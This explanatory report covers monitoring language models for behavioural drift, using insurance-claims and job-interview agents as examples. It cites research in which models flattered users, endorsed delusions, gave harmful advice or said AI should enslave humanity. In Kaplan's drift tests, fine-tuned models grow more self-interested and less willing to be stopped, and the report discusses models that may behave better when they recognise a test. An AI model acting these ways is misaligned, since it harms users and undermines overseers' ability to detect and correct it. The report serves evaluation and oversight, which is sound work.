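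OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

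The new version generally did well on OpenAI's stored tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. No test required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because the trial had gone well. The trial had the same weakness as the training, since both relied on what people liked at the time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* concedes that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A claims department that judged its agent by claimants' ratings could make the same mistake, because an agent that pays too readily will please them.

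The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that users complained about the new tone. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the same name had referred to the old model, the new model, and the new model with a changed system prompt.

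OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release. In this case, the developer admitted that its model had changed and accepted responsibility. But the model was holding conversations, not deciding claims, and OpenAI did not say how many people the model had harmed.

### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

Some changes are found only when someone repeats an old test. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots respond to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Each conversation began with one of 14 opening messages, and another AI model, Kimi K2, then played the user for 20 turns. Graders scored the chatbots for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and harmful behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true.

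In early October 2025, researchers tested ChatGPT-5 through the API under the name gpt-5-chat-latest. They compared the results with those from a mid-August test that used the same model name and the same 14 openings. The earlier test was part of SpiralBench, a benchmark created by one of the researchers. In August, the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour.

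GPT-4o's scores stayed about level over the same two months. Both models went through the same procedure, so a change in the simulated user or the grading is unlikely to have caused the reversal. The size of the reversal is less certain. Kirgis and colleagues describe it as tenfold in both directions, based on an automated grader's scores. Their human graders, who scored only the October conversations, gave a lower ratio of about 2.6 to 1 in favour of helpful behaviour.

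OpenAI had described gpt-5-chat-latest as pointing to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was currently using, so users could expect the model behind that name to change. Kirgis and colleagues argue that safety testing is "practically for naught" when a model can behave differently the next day under the same name and version. That warning is fair for names that can be switched to a new snapshot, but overstated for fixed snapshots.

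They also found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the ChatGPT website, although OpenAI presented the two as closely matched. An insurer should therefore test its agent's model through the same connection the agent uses, because typing a few claims into a chat window could give a misleading result.

### Testing for a change from outside

An outsider who only wants to know whether a model has changed can use a two-sample test. The tester collects answers to the same question on two dates and checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. This avoids grading long conversations, which is slow and requires someone to decide what counts as good behaviour.

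Suppose an insurer sends a borderline claim to its agent 50 times in March and 50 times in November. The agent approves it 35 times in March and 22 times in November. Under the null hypothesis that nothing has changed, the dates are just labels. The insurer can pool the 100 answers, shuffle the labels many times, and count how often the two groups differ by at least 13 approvals. This happens in fewer than 2% of shuffles, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

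A common measure of the gap between two distributions, P and Q, is the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

The sum runs over every possible answer a. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. In the example, approvals fall from 70% to 44% and refusals rise from 30% to 56%, so the distance is 0.26.

This works well for a borderline claim, but most claims are not borderline. If a model approves a claim 99.9% of the time, a small change in the model will hardly alter that rate, and the insurer would need a huge number of answers to detect the change. To detect it with few answers, the insurer needs questions on which the model is almost undecided.

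### How B3IT finds sensitive questions

Chauvin and colleagues built a test called Black-Box Border Input Tracking, or B3IT, around this idea. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the model favours the highest score. When only two tokens are in contention and the first one's score exceeds the second's by d, the probability of the first is:

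p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

The table shows how p responds when a small change in the model lowers d by 0.02.

| Temperature | Nearly tied: d goes from +0.01 to −0.01 | Clear favourite: d goes from 1.00 to 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.25% to 49.75% | 73.1% to 72.7% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% to 47.5% | 99.995% to 99.994% |
| 0.01 | 73% to 27% | Stays at almost exactly 100% |

Because of the near-tie, a tiny change in the scores produces a swing of 46 percentage points at a temperature of 0.01. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would need about 15 answers at each date for an 80% chance of detecting that change. At a temperature of 1, the tester would need about 157,000 answers at each date.

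The information that one answer carries about a small change in d is p(1 − p)/T², where T is the temperature. For an exact tie, p is one half, so the information is 1/(4T²), which grows without limit as the temperature falls towards zero. For a clear favourite, p(1 − p) shrinks even faster than T², so the information falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version for any number of tokens.

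The test then works as follows:

1. The tester sends many very short prompts to the model, three times each, at the lowest temperature available. Prompts that produce more than one first token are "border inputs". Three tries will reveal an even tie 75% of the time.
2. The tester picks five border inputs and sends each one 50 times to record how often each token appears.
3. At every later check, the tester sends each border input three more times and calculates the total variation distance from the recorded frequencies, averaged over the five.
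4. A lasting rise in that average suggests that the model has changed. If an even tie collapses to one of its two tokens, the distance for that input is 0.5, and if an entirely new token replaces both, it is 1.

A single high reading is weak evidence that a model has changed. If an unchanged model is equally likely to give either of two answers, three samples will all match a quarter of the time. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored live services, they counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more.

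Exact ties would almost never occur if the scores could take any value, but computers round the scores, and the calculations vary slightly from run to run. The researchers searched 131 services, each a single model at one hosting company, and found at least one border input on 102 of them. The method failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester could not see the first token.

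### Changes found in live services

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 services every day for 23 days in early 2026 and found lasting changes in eight of them. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes. On 29 January, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model about twice the size. Two of the other changes, both to a DeepSeek model, may have had a similar cause.

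Eight out of 53 is a high rate for three weeks, but it may not apply to the models that large insurers use. Most of the services were inexpensive, and many ran openly available models on another company's computers. The researchers also could not confirm what happened in the other seven cases, some of which may have been changes to hardware or software rather than new models.

### Cost and access

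Several other tests address the same problem and differ mainly in what the tester needs. Model equality testing, an earlier method, compares samples of longer answers from two sources. It needs no access to the model's internals, but the length of the answers makes it expensive. Chauvin and colleagues compared it with B3IT on nine small open models that they had altered by known amounts. They scored each method by the probability that it would rate a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. B3IT scored 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Model equality testing scored 0.61 at about the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

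*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares a service's answers with those of a genuine copy of the model, run by the tester. The tester sends each prompt to the service only once and to the copy many times, then ranks the service's answer among the copy's answers by how predictable its words are. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so over many prompts the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. Ranks that bunch together mean that the two models differ.

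This test can use ordinary prompts, whereas B3IT's are much more unusual. A dishonest provider would therefore struggle to recognise the test and send its requests to the genuine model. But the tester needs a copy of the model to run this test, which rules out closed models such as Claude and GPT.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that also works on closed models. The tester sends a model simple questions with a fixed set of answers, such as picking a letter, number or colour. Models differ in how often they choose each answer, so the frequencies act as a fingerprint. The tester then compares the fingerprint of a reseller's model with one from the developer's own service. An insurer could presumably also compare a service with its own earlier fingerprint. One audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048, so a daily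 audit would cost roughly $1 to $18 a year.

| Test | What the tester needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Answers from the service and from a trusted source or earlier date | Many longer answers; $67 a year for hourly checks in the B3IT comparison |
| Rank-based uniformity test | A genuine copy of the model, with access to its token probabilities | One request per prompt, plus the computers to run the copy |
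| B3IT | A low temperature setting and a visible first token | $2.20 a year for hourly checks in the same comparison |
| Fingerprint test | Answers from the service and from a trusted one | $0.003 to $0.048 for each audit |

An insurer could afford any of these tests except perhaps the rank-based one, which needs its own hardware. So cost is a weak excuse for a deployer or vendor that never checks whether its model has changed.

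### From an alarm to a decision

None of these tests shows whether an agent's decisions got worse, or even whether they changed. B3IT scored 0.87 at detecting models trained on a single extra example, a change that might not alter the outcome of any claim. Miao and colleagues found that a change in settings could trigger their test even when the model was the same, and the test cannot tell a change in settings from a change in the model. In April 2025, a test of this kind could have flagged both the release of the sycophantic GPT-4o and its withdrawal, without showing which was the improvement.

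The tests can also miss changes that matter. They send short prompts straight to the model, so they bypass the agent's instructions and memory. They may also miss a fault that affects only some requests. B3IT sends 15 requests at each check, so if 16% of requests were reaching faulty servers, only two or three of the 15 would be affected, which is probably too few to stand out.

An insurer can still use a cheap daily check to decide when to rerun its 200 stored claims. The old model may be gone by then, so the insurer needs to have the earlier answers on file. Suppose the check detects a lasting change on 12 May, and the rerun shows that the agent now approves 138 of the stored claims instead of 150. The insurer can enter the date in its change log, reopen the refusals made since then, and ask the vendor or developer what happened that day. If it compared only its results from January and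 July, it would have six months of refusals to search.

The stored claims would show that the agent had become stricter, but not whether it would also be stricter in other kinds of work. To find out which disposition changed, the insurer would need questions written to measure it and a known margin of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* is meant to provide both.

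## A calibrated test for shifts in disposition

In October 2026 Jerry Kaplan, who lectures in computer science at Stanford University, published *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. In his method, a tester asks a model the same questions before and after a change, measures how far each disposition has moved, and states the margin of error. Tests of a model's identity can detect only that something changed. Kaplan tried the method on two chat models after deliberately changing their dispositions. The results are evidence about how well a test can detect drift, not evidence that drift changed the decision on anyone's claim or job application.

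### Emergent misalignment

To check the test, Kaplan needed models whose dispositions had definitely changed, and produced them through an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones. After they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began giving violent advice and declaring that AI should enslave humanity. About 20% of its answers to a set of questions unrelated to coding were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to its developer's intentions. Before this training, 0% were, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese summary of the research.

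*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course. The model therefore seems to learn from the intent the examples imply as well as from the code. Similarly, if a vendor fine-tunes a model on an insurer's past decisions, and many of those decisions refused valid claims, the model might become less honest in other work too. These experiments did not test claims decisions, however.

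### Stems, paraphrases and pairs

Kaplan calls each underlying question a stem, and groups the stems into batteries that each measure one disposition.

| Battery | Answer that counts as aligned | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Declines resources, access or autonomy that the task does not need | 30 stems, 180 paraphrases |
| Oversight | Accepts being stopped or modified | 30 stems, 180 paraphrases |
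| Harmful requests | Refuses | 35 single questions |

The test then works as follows:

1. A language model writes six paraphrases of each self-interest and oversight stem, and a person reviews them.
2. The model under test answers every question twice.
3. An AI judge, which is another language model, sorts each answer into a category. On oversight, for example, the model may accept being stopped, accept only on conditions, or refuse. Only full acceptance counts as aligned.
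4. The tester compares each answer with the answer to the same question from the other version of the model. Drift is the difference in the share of aligned answers, in percentage points.

Pairing the answers in this way removes the differences in difficulty between questions, because a hard question lowers both versions' scores.

The 180 paraphrases are not 180 independent observations. If a model misreads a question about server access, it will probably misread all six versions of it. Suppose each stem has m paraphrases, and the correlation between the answers to them is ρ. The variance of the average is then larger than it would be for unrelated questions by this factor:

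1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With six paraphrases and a correlation of 0.4, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3, so 180 answers carry as much information as 60 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, they carry only as much as 30. In Kaplan's data, the correlation among paraphrases increased the variance of a comparison by up to three times.

Kaplan allows for this by resampling whole stems. A computer draws 30 stems at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, keeps each stem's paraphrases together, and recalculates the drift. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Resampling the 180 paraphrases separately would usually make the interval too narrow, and an analyst could then mistake noise for drift.

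### How small a shift the test can detect

In the null test, Kaplan compared two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. The true difference is zero even if the judge is biased, because a lenient judge is equally lenient towards both sets. Kaplan ran the test on 40 configurations, each a model with particular training and settings. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Two of the 40 confidence intervals excluded zero, which is the number expected by chance if 5% of intervals miss the true value.

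A null test can also expose faults in the testing software. Kaplan developed the method in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), which compared ways of making models cheaper to run. One null condition used a technique that provably leaves a model's answers unchanged on average, and it revealed two software defects that would otherwise have looked like a loss of quality.

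The smallest shift that the test detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. This is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives the 80% chance of detection. The table shows this threshold for three comparisons in which Kaplan found little or no drift. "Reasoning" here means the text that some models write before answering, which an operator can shorten or switch off.

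| Model | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 3.2 points | 5.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 8.0 points | 8.7 points | 21.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 points | 11.3 points | 19.6 points |

The test is more precise when a model nearly always gives the same kind of answer. The variance of a yes-or-no result is p(1 − p), where p is the share of aligned answers. Qwen with reasoning on was aligned about 95% of the time on self-interest, which gives 0.05, while Llama was aligned about 63% of the time, which gives 0.23. However, a high starting score leaves almost no room to measure an improvement.

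Adding more stems would improve the test more than using a better judge. When the judge rescored 600 answers, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and it accounted for 2 to 16% of the noise in the comparisons. Most of the rest came from the randomness of the models. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many stems.

Kaplan also reports how large a shift the test could have missed when it finds none. This bound is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% confidence interval. In one comparison, the measured drift was −1.2 points and the interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound was 2.9 points. In another, the drift was −4.7 points and the interval ran from −9.2 to +0.3, so the bound was 9.2 points. Neither result was statistically significant, but only the first is good evidence that little changed.

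Many published figures on misalignment lack this precision. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from 0.9% would take about 4,000 independent answers from each model, whereas a common test of emergent misalignment uses only eight questions. The choice of judge also affects the measured rate. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judges and cut-off rules and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. A tester who changes the judge between two tests could therefore report a large shift in a model that has not changed.

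### Training with a rising share of harmful advice

Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen and Llama on 6,000 medical questions with answers. In some versions every answer was correct, and in others a set share, from 1% to 100%, was subtly harmful. These known shares can be used to calibrate a test, because a sound test should give a larger reading as the harmful share rises.

Kaplan measured drift relative to a version of each model trained only on correct advice, since even harmless training can change a model. After training on correct advice, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's fell by 31 points with reasoning off. Comparing the models trained on harmful advice with the original models would also have counted this drop as an effect of the harmful advice.

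With reasoning on and only harmful training answers, Qwen changed by different amounts on the three batteries.

| Battery | Trained on correct advice | Trained on harmful advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 96.6% aligned | 84.5% aligned | −12.1 points |
| Oversight | 88.5% aligned | 85.8% aligned | −2.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 78.6% refused | 62.3% refused | −16.3 points |

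The oversight result is too small to distinguish from noise. In Llama, which has no reasoning step, self-interest fell by 19 points when 75% of the training answers were harmful and by 31 points when all of them were.

The effect also appeared outside medicine. Llama trained on risky financial advice scored 41 points lower on self-interest than Llama trained on prudent advice. Qwen with reasoning on fell by 6 points, but the drop was no longer significant once Kaplan excluded answers based on a misunderstanding of the question.

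### What an overall score would have hidden

Before these experiments, Kaplan ran a broader test of seven dispositions on Qwen with reasoning on. After fully harmful training, the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points and the score for oversight by about 16, although the oversight result was borderline. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, with a confidence interval from −8.2 to +2.4, so on that measure the model appeared not to have changed.

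If seven dispositions count equally, an 18-point fall in one of them lowers the average by only 2.6 points, and small rises elsewhere can cancel part of that. The preliminary run was too small to measure each disposition well, and picking out the largest of several noisy results tends to overstate it. Kaplan therefore wrote new stems for self-interest and oversight. On the new stems, self-interest fell by 12 points, a smaller but still clear drop.

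A much larger comparison also found that models with the same overall score can behave differently. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They expressed each change as a fraction of the most the model could have worsened. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the common eight-question test, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The overall score still tracked the total amount of change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. For an agent that makes decisions, however, the type of misbehaviour matters more than the total. An insurer would respond differently to an agent that had begun to discriminate than to one that had begun to flatter its users.

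### The shift that reasoning concealed

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers barely changed until 90% of its training answers were harmful. Kaplan then switched reasoning off and tested the same fine-tuned models again.

| Harmful share of training answers | Self-interest drift, reasoning on | Self-interest drift, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
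|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 points | −36.1 points | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points | 7% | 54% |

The training had therefore changed the model well before its usual answers changed. The 75% model would have passed a test with reasoning on, even though it gave harmful answers to two in five medical questions with reasoning off.

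A short stretch of reasoning was enough to hide most of this drift. In a separate run, the 75% model's drift fell from 21 points without reasoning to 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning, even though Kaplan usually cut the model off before it finished. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as repeated dots, also seemed to hide some of the drift, but much less than real reasoning did.

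Kaplan checked whether the model reached harmful conclusions in its reasoning but then gave harmless answers. This happened in fewer than 2% of replies, so deliberate concealment is an unlikely explanation. One possibility is that the training examples contained no reasoning, and so mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning gives the model's original safety training more influence over the answer. Reasoning also pushed every version towards the top of the scale, which leaves less room for differences between them, but that can't account for a gap of 30 points.

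Part of the apparent stability came from the procedure. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded any reply in which the model ran out of tokens while reasoning, and asked the question again. When Kaplan instead stopped the reasoning at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, a drift of about 4 points appeared at the 75% share. The longest stretches of reasoning may have led to worse answers.

Reasoning does not make every model safer. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open models on harmful and harmless requests. Switching reasoning on changed the usual decision for at most 30% of requests, and no model improved on both kinds. *One Model, Two Modes* (2026) found that models that handle both images and text were consistently less safe with reasoning on. The safer setting evidently depends on the model, so Kaplan's advice to test both ways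 is sound even where the direction of the effect differs.

An insurer that reduces an agent's reasoning to save money could therefore change the agent's decisions, even if the model and instructions stay the same. The reasoning setting should be recorded in the change log, and any change to it should trigger a new test.

The answer format can also conceal a shift. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary conversations and insecure code. When the code made up 20% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the answers to standard questions were misaligned. The figure rose to 22.3% when the model was instructed to lay out its answers like computer code. Claims agents often have to return decisions in a structured format that other software can read, so their tests should use the same format.

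### Persona vectors and internal readings

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can also look for drift in its activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a persona vector as the difference between the average activations of two groups of responses, one that shows a trait and one that does not. A shift in the model's activations along this vector suggests that the trait has become stronger or weaker.

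Kaplan used a related method from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. For each of seven traits, such as honesty or power-seeking, they gave a model five instructions that embody the trait and five that contradict it, each followed by the same 30 questions. They then subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to a length of one to get the direction d. If h is the model's average activation on a separate set of neutral prompts, the reading for the trait is:

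s = h · d

Drift is the change in s after training. In Qwen, the power-seeking reading reached 20% of its full shift when a quarter of the training answers were harmful, 49% at half and 71% at three-quarters. Self-interest in the answers Qwen gave without reasoning agreed with this reading, also reaching 71% of its full shift at three-quarters. The answers it gave with reasoning showed almost no shift.

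Internal readings may also give an earlier warning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature that OpenAI researchers found inside GPT-4o. The feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was harmful, but the model's answers showed no misalignment until the harmful share was somewhere between 25% and 75%.

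But the readings also respond to harmless changes. Training Qwen on correct medical advice alone shifted its power-seeking reading by about twice the extra shift that harmful advice caused, but its answers did not become more self-interested, so a tester who saw only the reading could raise a false alarm. Nghiem and colleagues also found large shifts after benign training, although the pattern across all seven traits still separated harmful from harmless runs. An insurer that uses a closed model such as Claude or GPT can't take these readings, but it may be able to compare the model's answers at different reasoning settings.

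### What the test could miss

Kaplan fine-tuned and tested two small open-weight models, and larger models might respond differently. In the comparison by Domingues and colleagues, the two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, shifted least, and Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. Its unusual architecture may have limited what fine-tuning could alter, so this result does not show that newer models generally resist drift. Kaplan also did not test a developer's update, the kind of change an insurer is most likely to encounter.

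Another experiment concerns drift caused by an agent's own conversation. Before each question, Kaplan inserted 100 exchanges in which the original Qwen appeared to have given harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, the model's self-interest score stayed within 1 point and it gave no harmful medical answers. However, it ran out of tokens on 46 of 240 medical questions, compared with none when the earlier advice was correct. In a claims department, this problem would appear as unfinished cases rather than stricter decisions.

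A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave better than usual. Two AI judges gave Kaplan's questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how much they resembled a test. The self-interest stems that looked most like tests drifted no less than the others, so the resemblance did not seem to affect the results. This check is reassuring about accidental drift, but it could not rule out a model that deliberately behaves well when it recognises a test. Questions drawn unpredictably from real work would make the test harder to recognise.

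Kaplan argues that the judge need not be more capable than the model it grades, because its biases cancel when it scores both versions in the same way. This holds for constant biases, but if an update changed a model's style and the judge favoured the new style, its scores would show drift even where the substance had not changed. The null test would not detect this, because it compares answers from the same version, which share a style. Human checking was also limited, as Kaplan labelled only 20 answers by hand, and an AI assistant labelled those and 40 more.

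A battery cannot measure a disposition that its stems leave out. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) offers a partial remedy. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from two versions and proposes a way the versions differ. The researchers then test whether that difference holds in answers the model has not seen. An insurer could use such a search to decide which stems to add.

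### Illustration: an insurer's test for strictness

A hypothetical insurer wants to know whether its claims agent becomes stricter on borderline claims after an update. Its staff write 30 scenarios that experienced assessors find hard to decide, such as a claimant who has photographs of spoiled food but no receipts. They produce six versions of each, changing the wording and the order of the documents but no relevant fact. The set contains only cases where a change in strictness should show, unlike a fixed case set that mirrors ordinary claims. The agent returns "approve" or "refuse" in a set format, so the insurer doesn't need an AI judge to classify the answers.

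In the null test, the insurer runs all 180 claims twice on the unchanged agent. Suppose 18 decisions differ, with ten approvals becoming refusals and eight refusals becoming approvals. Approvals fall by a net two claims, or 1.1 percentage points, and the disagreement rate is 10%.

The insurer checks the test by making changes of known size. It tells a copy of the agent to require receipts for items worth more than $200, then $100, then $50. Approvals should fall at each step. If they don't, the test claims are a poor measure of strictness and the staff need to write better ones.

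**The smallest shift worth detecting.** The insurer handles 10,000 borderline claims a year and decides that a shift of 5 points, affecting 500 people, would justify an investigation. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of AI systems that answer questions about videos, gives a formula for comparing paired yes-or-no results. With an added factor f for the correlation among versions of the same scenario, it becomes:

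smallest detectable shift = 2.8 × √(f × disagreement rate / number of claims)

If f is 2, the insurer can reliably detect only a shift of 2.8 × √(2 × 0.10 / 180), or about 9 points, with 180 claims. To detect a shift of 5 points, it needs about 630 claims, or 105 scenarios with six versions each. It should allow some margin, because a real update could raise the disagreement rate.

After the update, the insurer runs the larger set on the old and new agents, using the live reasoning setting and any lower setting it might adopt. The standard error is about 1.8 points. The table shows how the insurer could interpret three possible results.

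| Change in approvals | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 points | −9.5 to −2.5 | −8.9 to −3.1 | The agent has become stricter |
| −1 point | −4.5 to +2.5 | −3.9 to +1.9 | Any shift is probably smaller than 5 points |
| −3 points | −6.5 to +0.5 | −5.9 to −0.1 | Undecided |

In the undecided case, the insurer can't report that the agent is unchanged, because a shift of more than 5 points is still plausible. Another 105 scenarios would lower the smallest detectable shift to about 3.5 points.

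## A job-interview agent measured over six months

Kaplan's test gives a model the same stored questions before and after a change. A firm cannot repeat a live job interview this way, because applicants differ and their answers depend on what the interviewer asks. To find out whether its interviewing agent has changed, the firm must score new interviews, so its results also depend on who applied and who did the scoring.

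In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied Zara, an agent that interviews job applicants by voice and video for the recruitment company micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 of Zara's interviews between March and August 2026, and support tickets extended the record to mid-September. The study is good evidence that the quality of the interviews changed while Zara was in use, but it does not show whether this affected who got jobs. micro1 is both deployer and vendor, since it also offers Zara to other employers through a Microsoft marketplace listing, *Zara AI Recruiter*.

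The researchers have ties to the company. Mark Esposito is micro1's chief economist as well as a professor at Northeastern University, according to Tech Policy Press' *Mark Esposito*. Liu Zhang, of Harvard University, had already co-written *No Last Mile* (Ansari et al., 2026) with Esposito and micro1's chief executive, Ali Ansari. The paper argues that AI systems will keep needing human evaluation even as models improve. micro1 quotes Esposito on its product page as saying that the AI interview "did a phenomenal job". The study of Zara lists no affiliations and has no disclosure statement. It reports several findings unfavourable to the firm, including a period in which serious failures more than doubled, but the recordings, change log and ticket counts all came from micro1.

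### What the reviewers scored

The reviewers worked through 14 batches of recordings, roughly one a fortnight. Their checklist had nine families of items: conversation structure, interruption handling, latency (how long Zara takes to reply), speech pacing, coherence, synchronisation of sound and picture, frozen video, audio quality and interview outcome. An interview's score in each family was the share of items it passed, and the average of the nine scores formed an index. Reviewers also flagged critical failures (faults serious enough to be deal-breakers) and gave an overall impression from 1 to 10.

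Zhang and Esposito report the index in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary across recordings. Reviewer A scored interviews in every batch. Reviewer B joined in May and scored interviews in nine batches. Reviewer C scored only 47 recordings, all in one batch.

### A stricter reviewer or a worse agent

The study treats each score as the sum of three parts:

y = θ + γ + ε

Here y is the score, θ is the agent's true state at the time of the batch, γ is the reviewer's severity (negative for a harsh reviewer), and ε is noise, such as an applicant's poor internet connection. A lower score could therefore mean a worse agent, a stricter reviewer or noise.

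Averaging scores from many interviews reduces the noise but doesn't remove the effect of a reviewer's severity. To remove that effect, at least two reviewers have to score interviews from the same batch. For example, reviewer A could score all of batch 1, and A and B could each score half of batch 2.

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A's average | 80 | 86 |
| Reviewer B's average | – | 76 |
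| Average of all scores | 80 | 81 |

Both reviewers scored the same agent in batch 2, so the 10-point gap between them measures how much more severely B scores than A. Reviewer A applied the same standard in both batches, so the rise from 80 to 86 measures the agent's improvement. Most of that improvement doesn't show in the overall average. If B had replaced A completely, the average would have fallen from 80 to 76, and nobody could have told whether the agent had got worse.

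At micro1, adding a stricter reviewer hid most of the rise in interview scores. Within the same batches, reviewer B scored interviews 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A. By 10 August, B was scoring 112 of the 260 recordings, or 43%, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34. Between 9 May, before B started, and 10 August, the adjusted index rose by 0.48, but the raw average rose by only 0.13.

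The method assumes that neither reviewer received harder interviews and that the gap between their scores stayed constant. The gap was negative in all nine shared batches but ranged in size from 0.53 to 0.90, so treating it as constant is only an approximation. Reviewer A's scores alone are a useful check because they need no adjustment for B. They show an improvement of 0.12 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.10 for the adjusted scores and almost zero for the raw average.

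A single correction for severity would not have worked for the whole checklist, because B was stricter than A by 1.40 standard deviations on latency but by only 0.13 on conversation structure. The two agreed on whether the video had frozen, which is a matter of fact, but disagreed on how long a pause was too long. B was more lenient than A about critical failures, flagging them in 2.0% of interviews compared with A's 5.0%.

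### Hawks, doves and AI judges

Medical examiners have long called strict markers hawks and lenient ones doves. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency*, estimated examiners' severity in a British clinical examination taken by 10,145 candidates. Two examiners marked each candidate on every task, so the researchers could compare their marks for the same performance. Severity accounted for 12% of the variation in marks, according to a later review, *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments*. In a communication skills examination, it accounted for 44%, over four times as much as the students' ability.

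The share was similar at micro1, where the date of an interview explained 1.4% of the variation in the index. Adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%.

Replacing human reviewers with AI judges would not solve the problem. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models mark student essays and found that the harshest and most lenient differed by 219 points on a scale of 1,000. Their scores still correlated about equally well with human marks, because correlation reflects how a judge ranks the essays and is unaffected by how high its marks are overall. Switching to a new version of a judge shifted its marks by up to 133 points.

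Sunkavalli recommends having the judge rescore a fixed set of essays at intervals. With only 20 essays, this check caught four of the five shifts between versions. micro1 could check its human reviewers the same way by mixing some March recordings into the August batch without telling them. This could show whether A and B both became more lenient over the summer, which would raise the scores as though Zara had improved. Using overlapping reviewers cannot rule that out, so Zhang and Esposito have to assume it did not happen.

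### What changed between March and August

After adjustment for reviewers, the index rose by 0.53 standard deviations between 29 March and 10 August (95% interval roughly 0.39 to 0.67). Conversation structure improved most, with the share of interviews that lost marks for it falling from 63% to 23%. The share with poorly synchronised sound and picture fell from 16% to nearly zero, and the share with latency problems fell from 28% to 11%. Testing nine families at once makes a chance finding more likely, and only the improvement in conversation structure remains statistically significant under the strictest correction for this.

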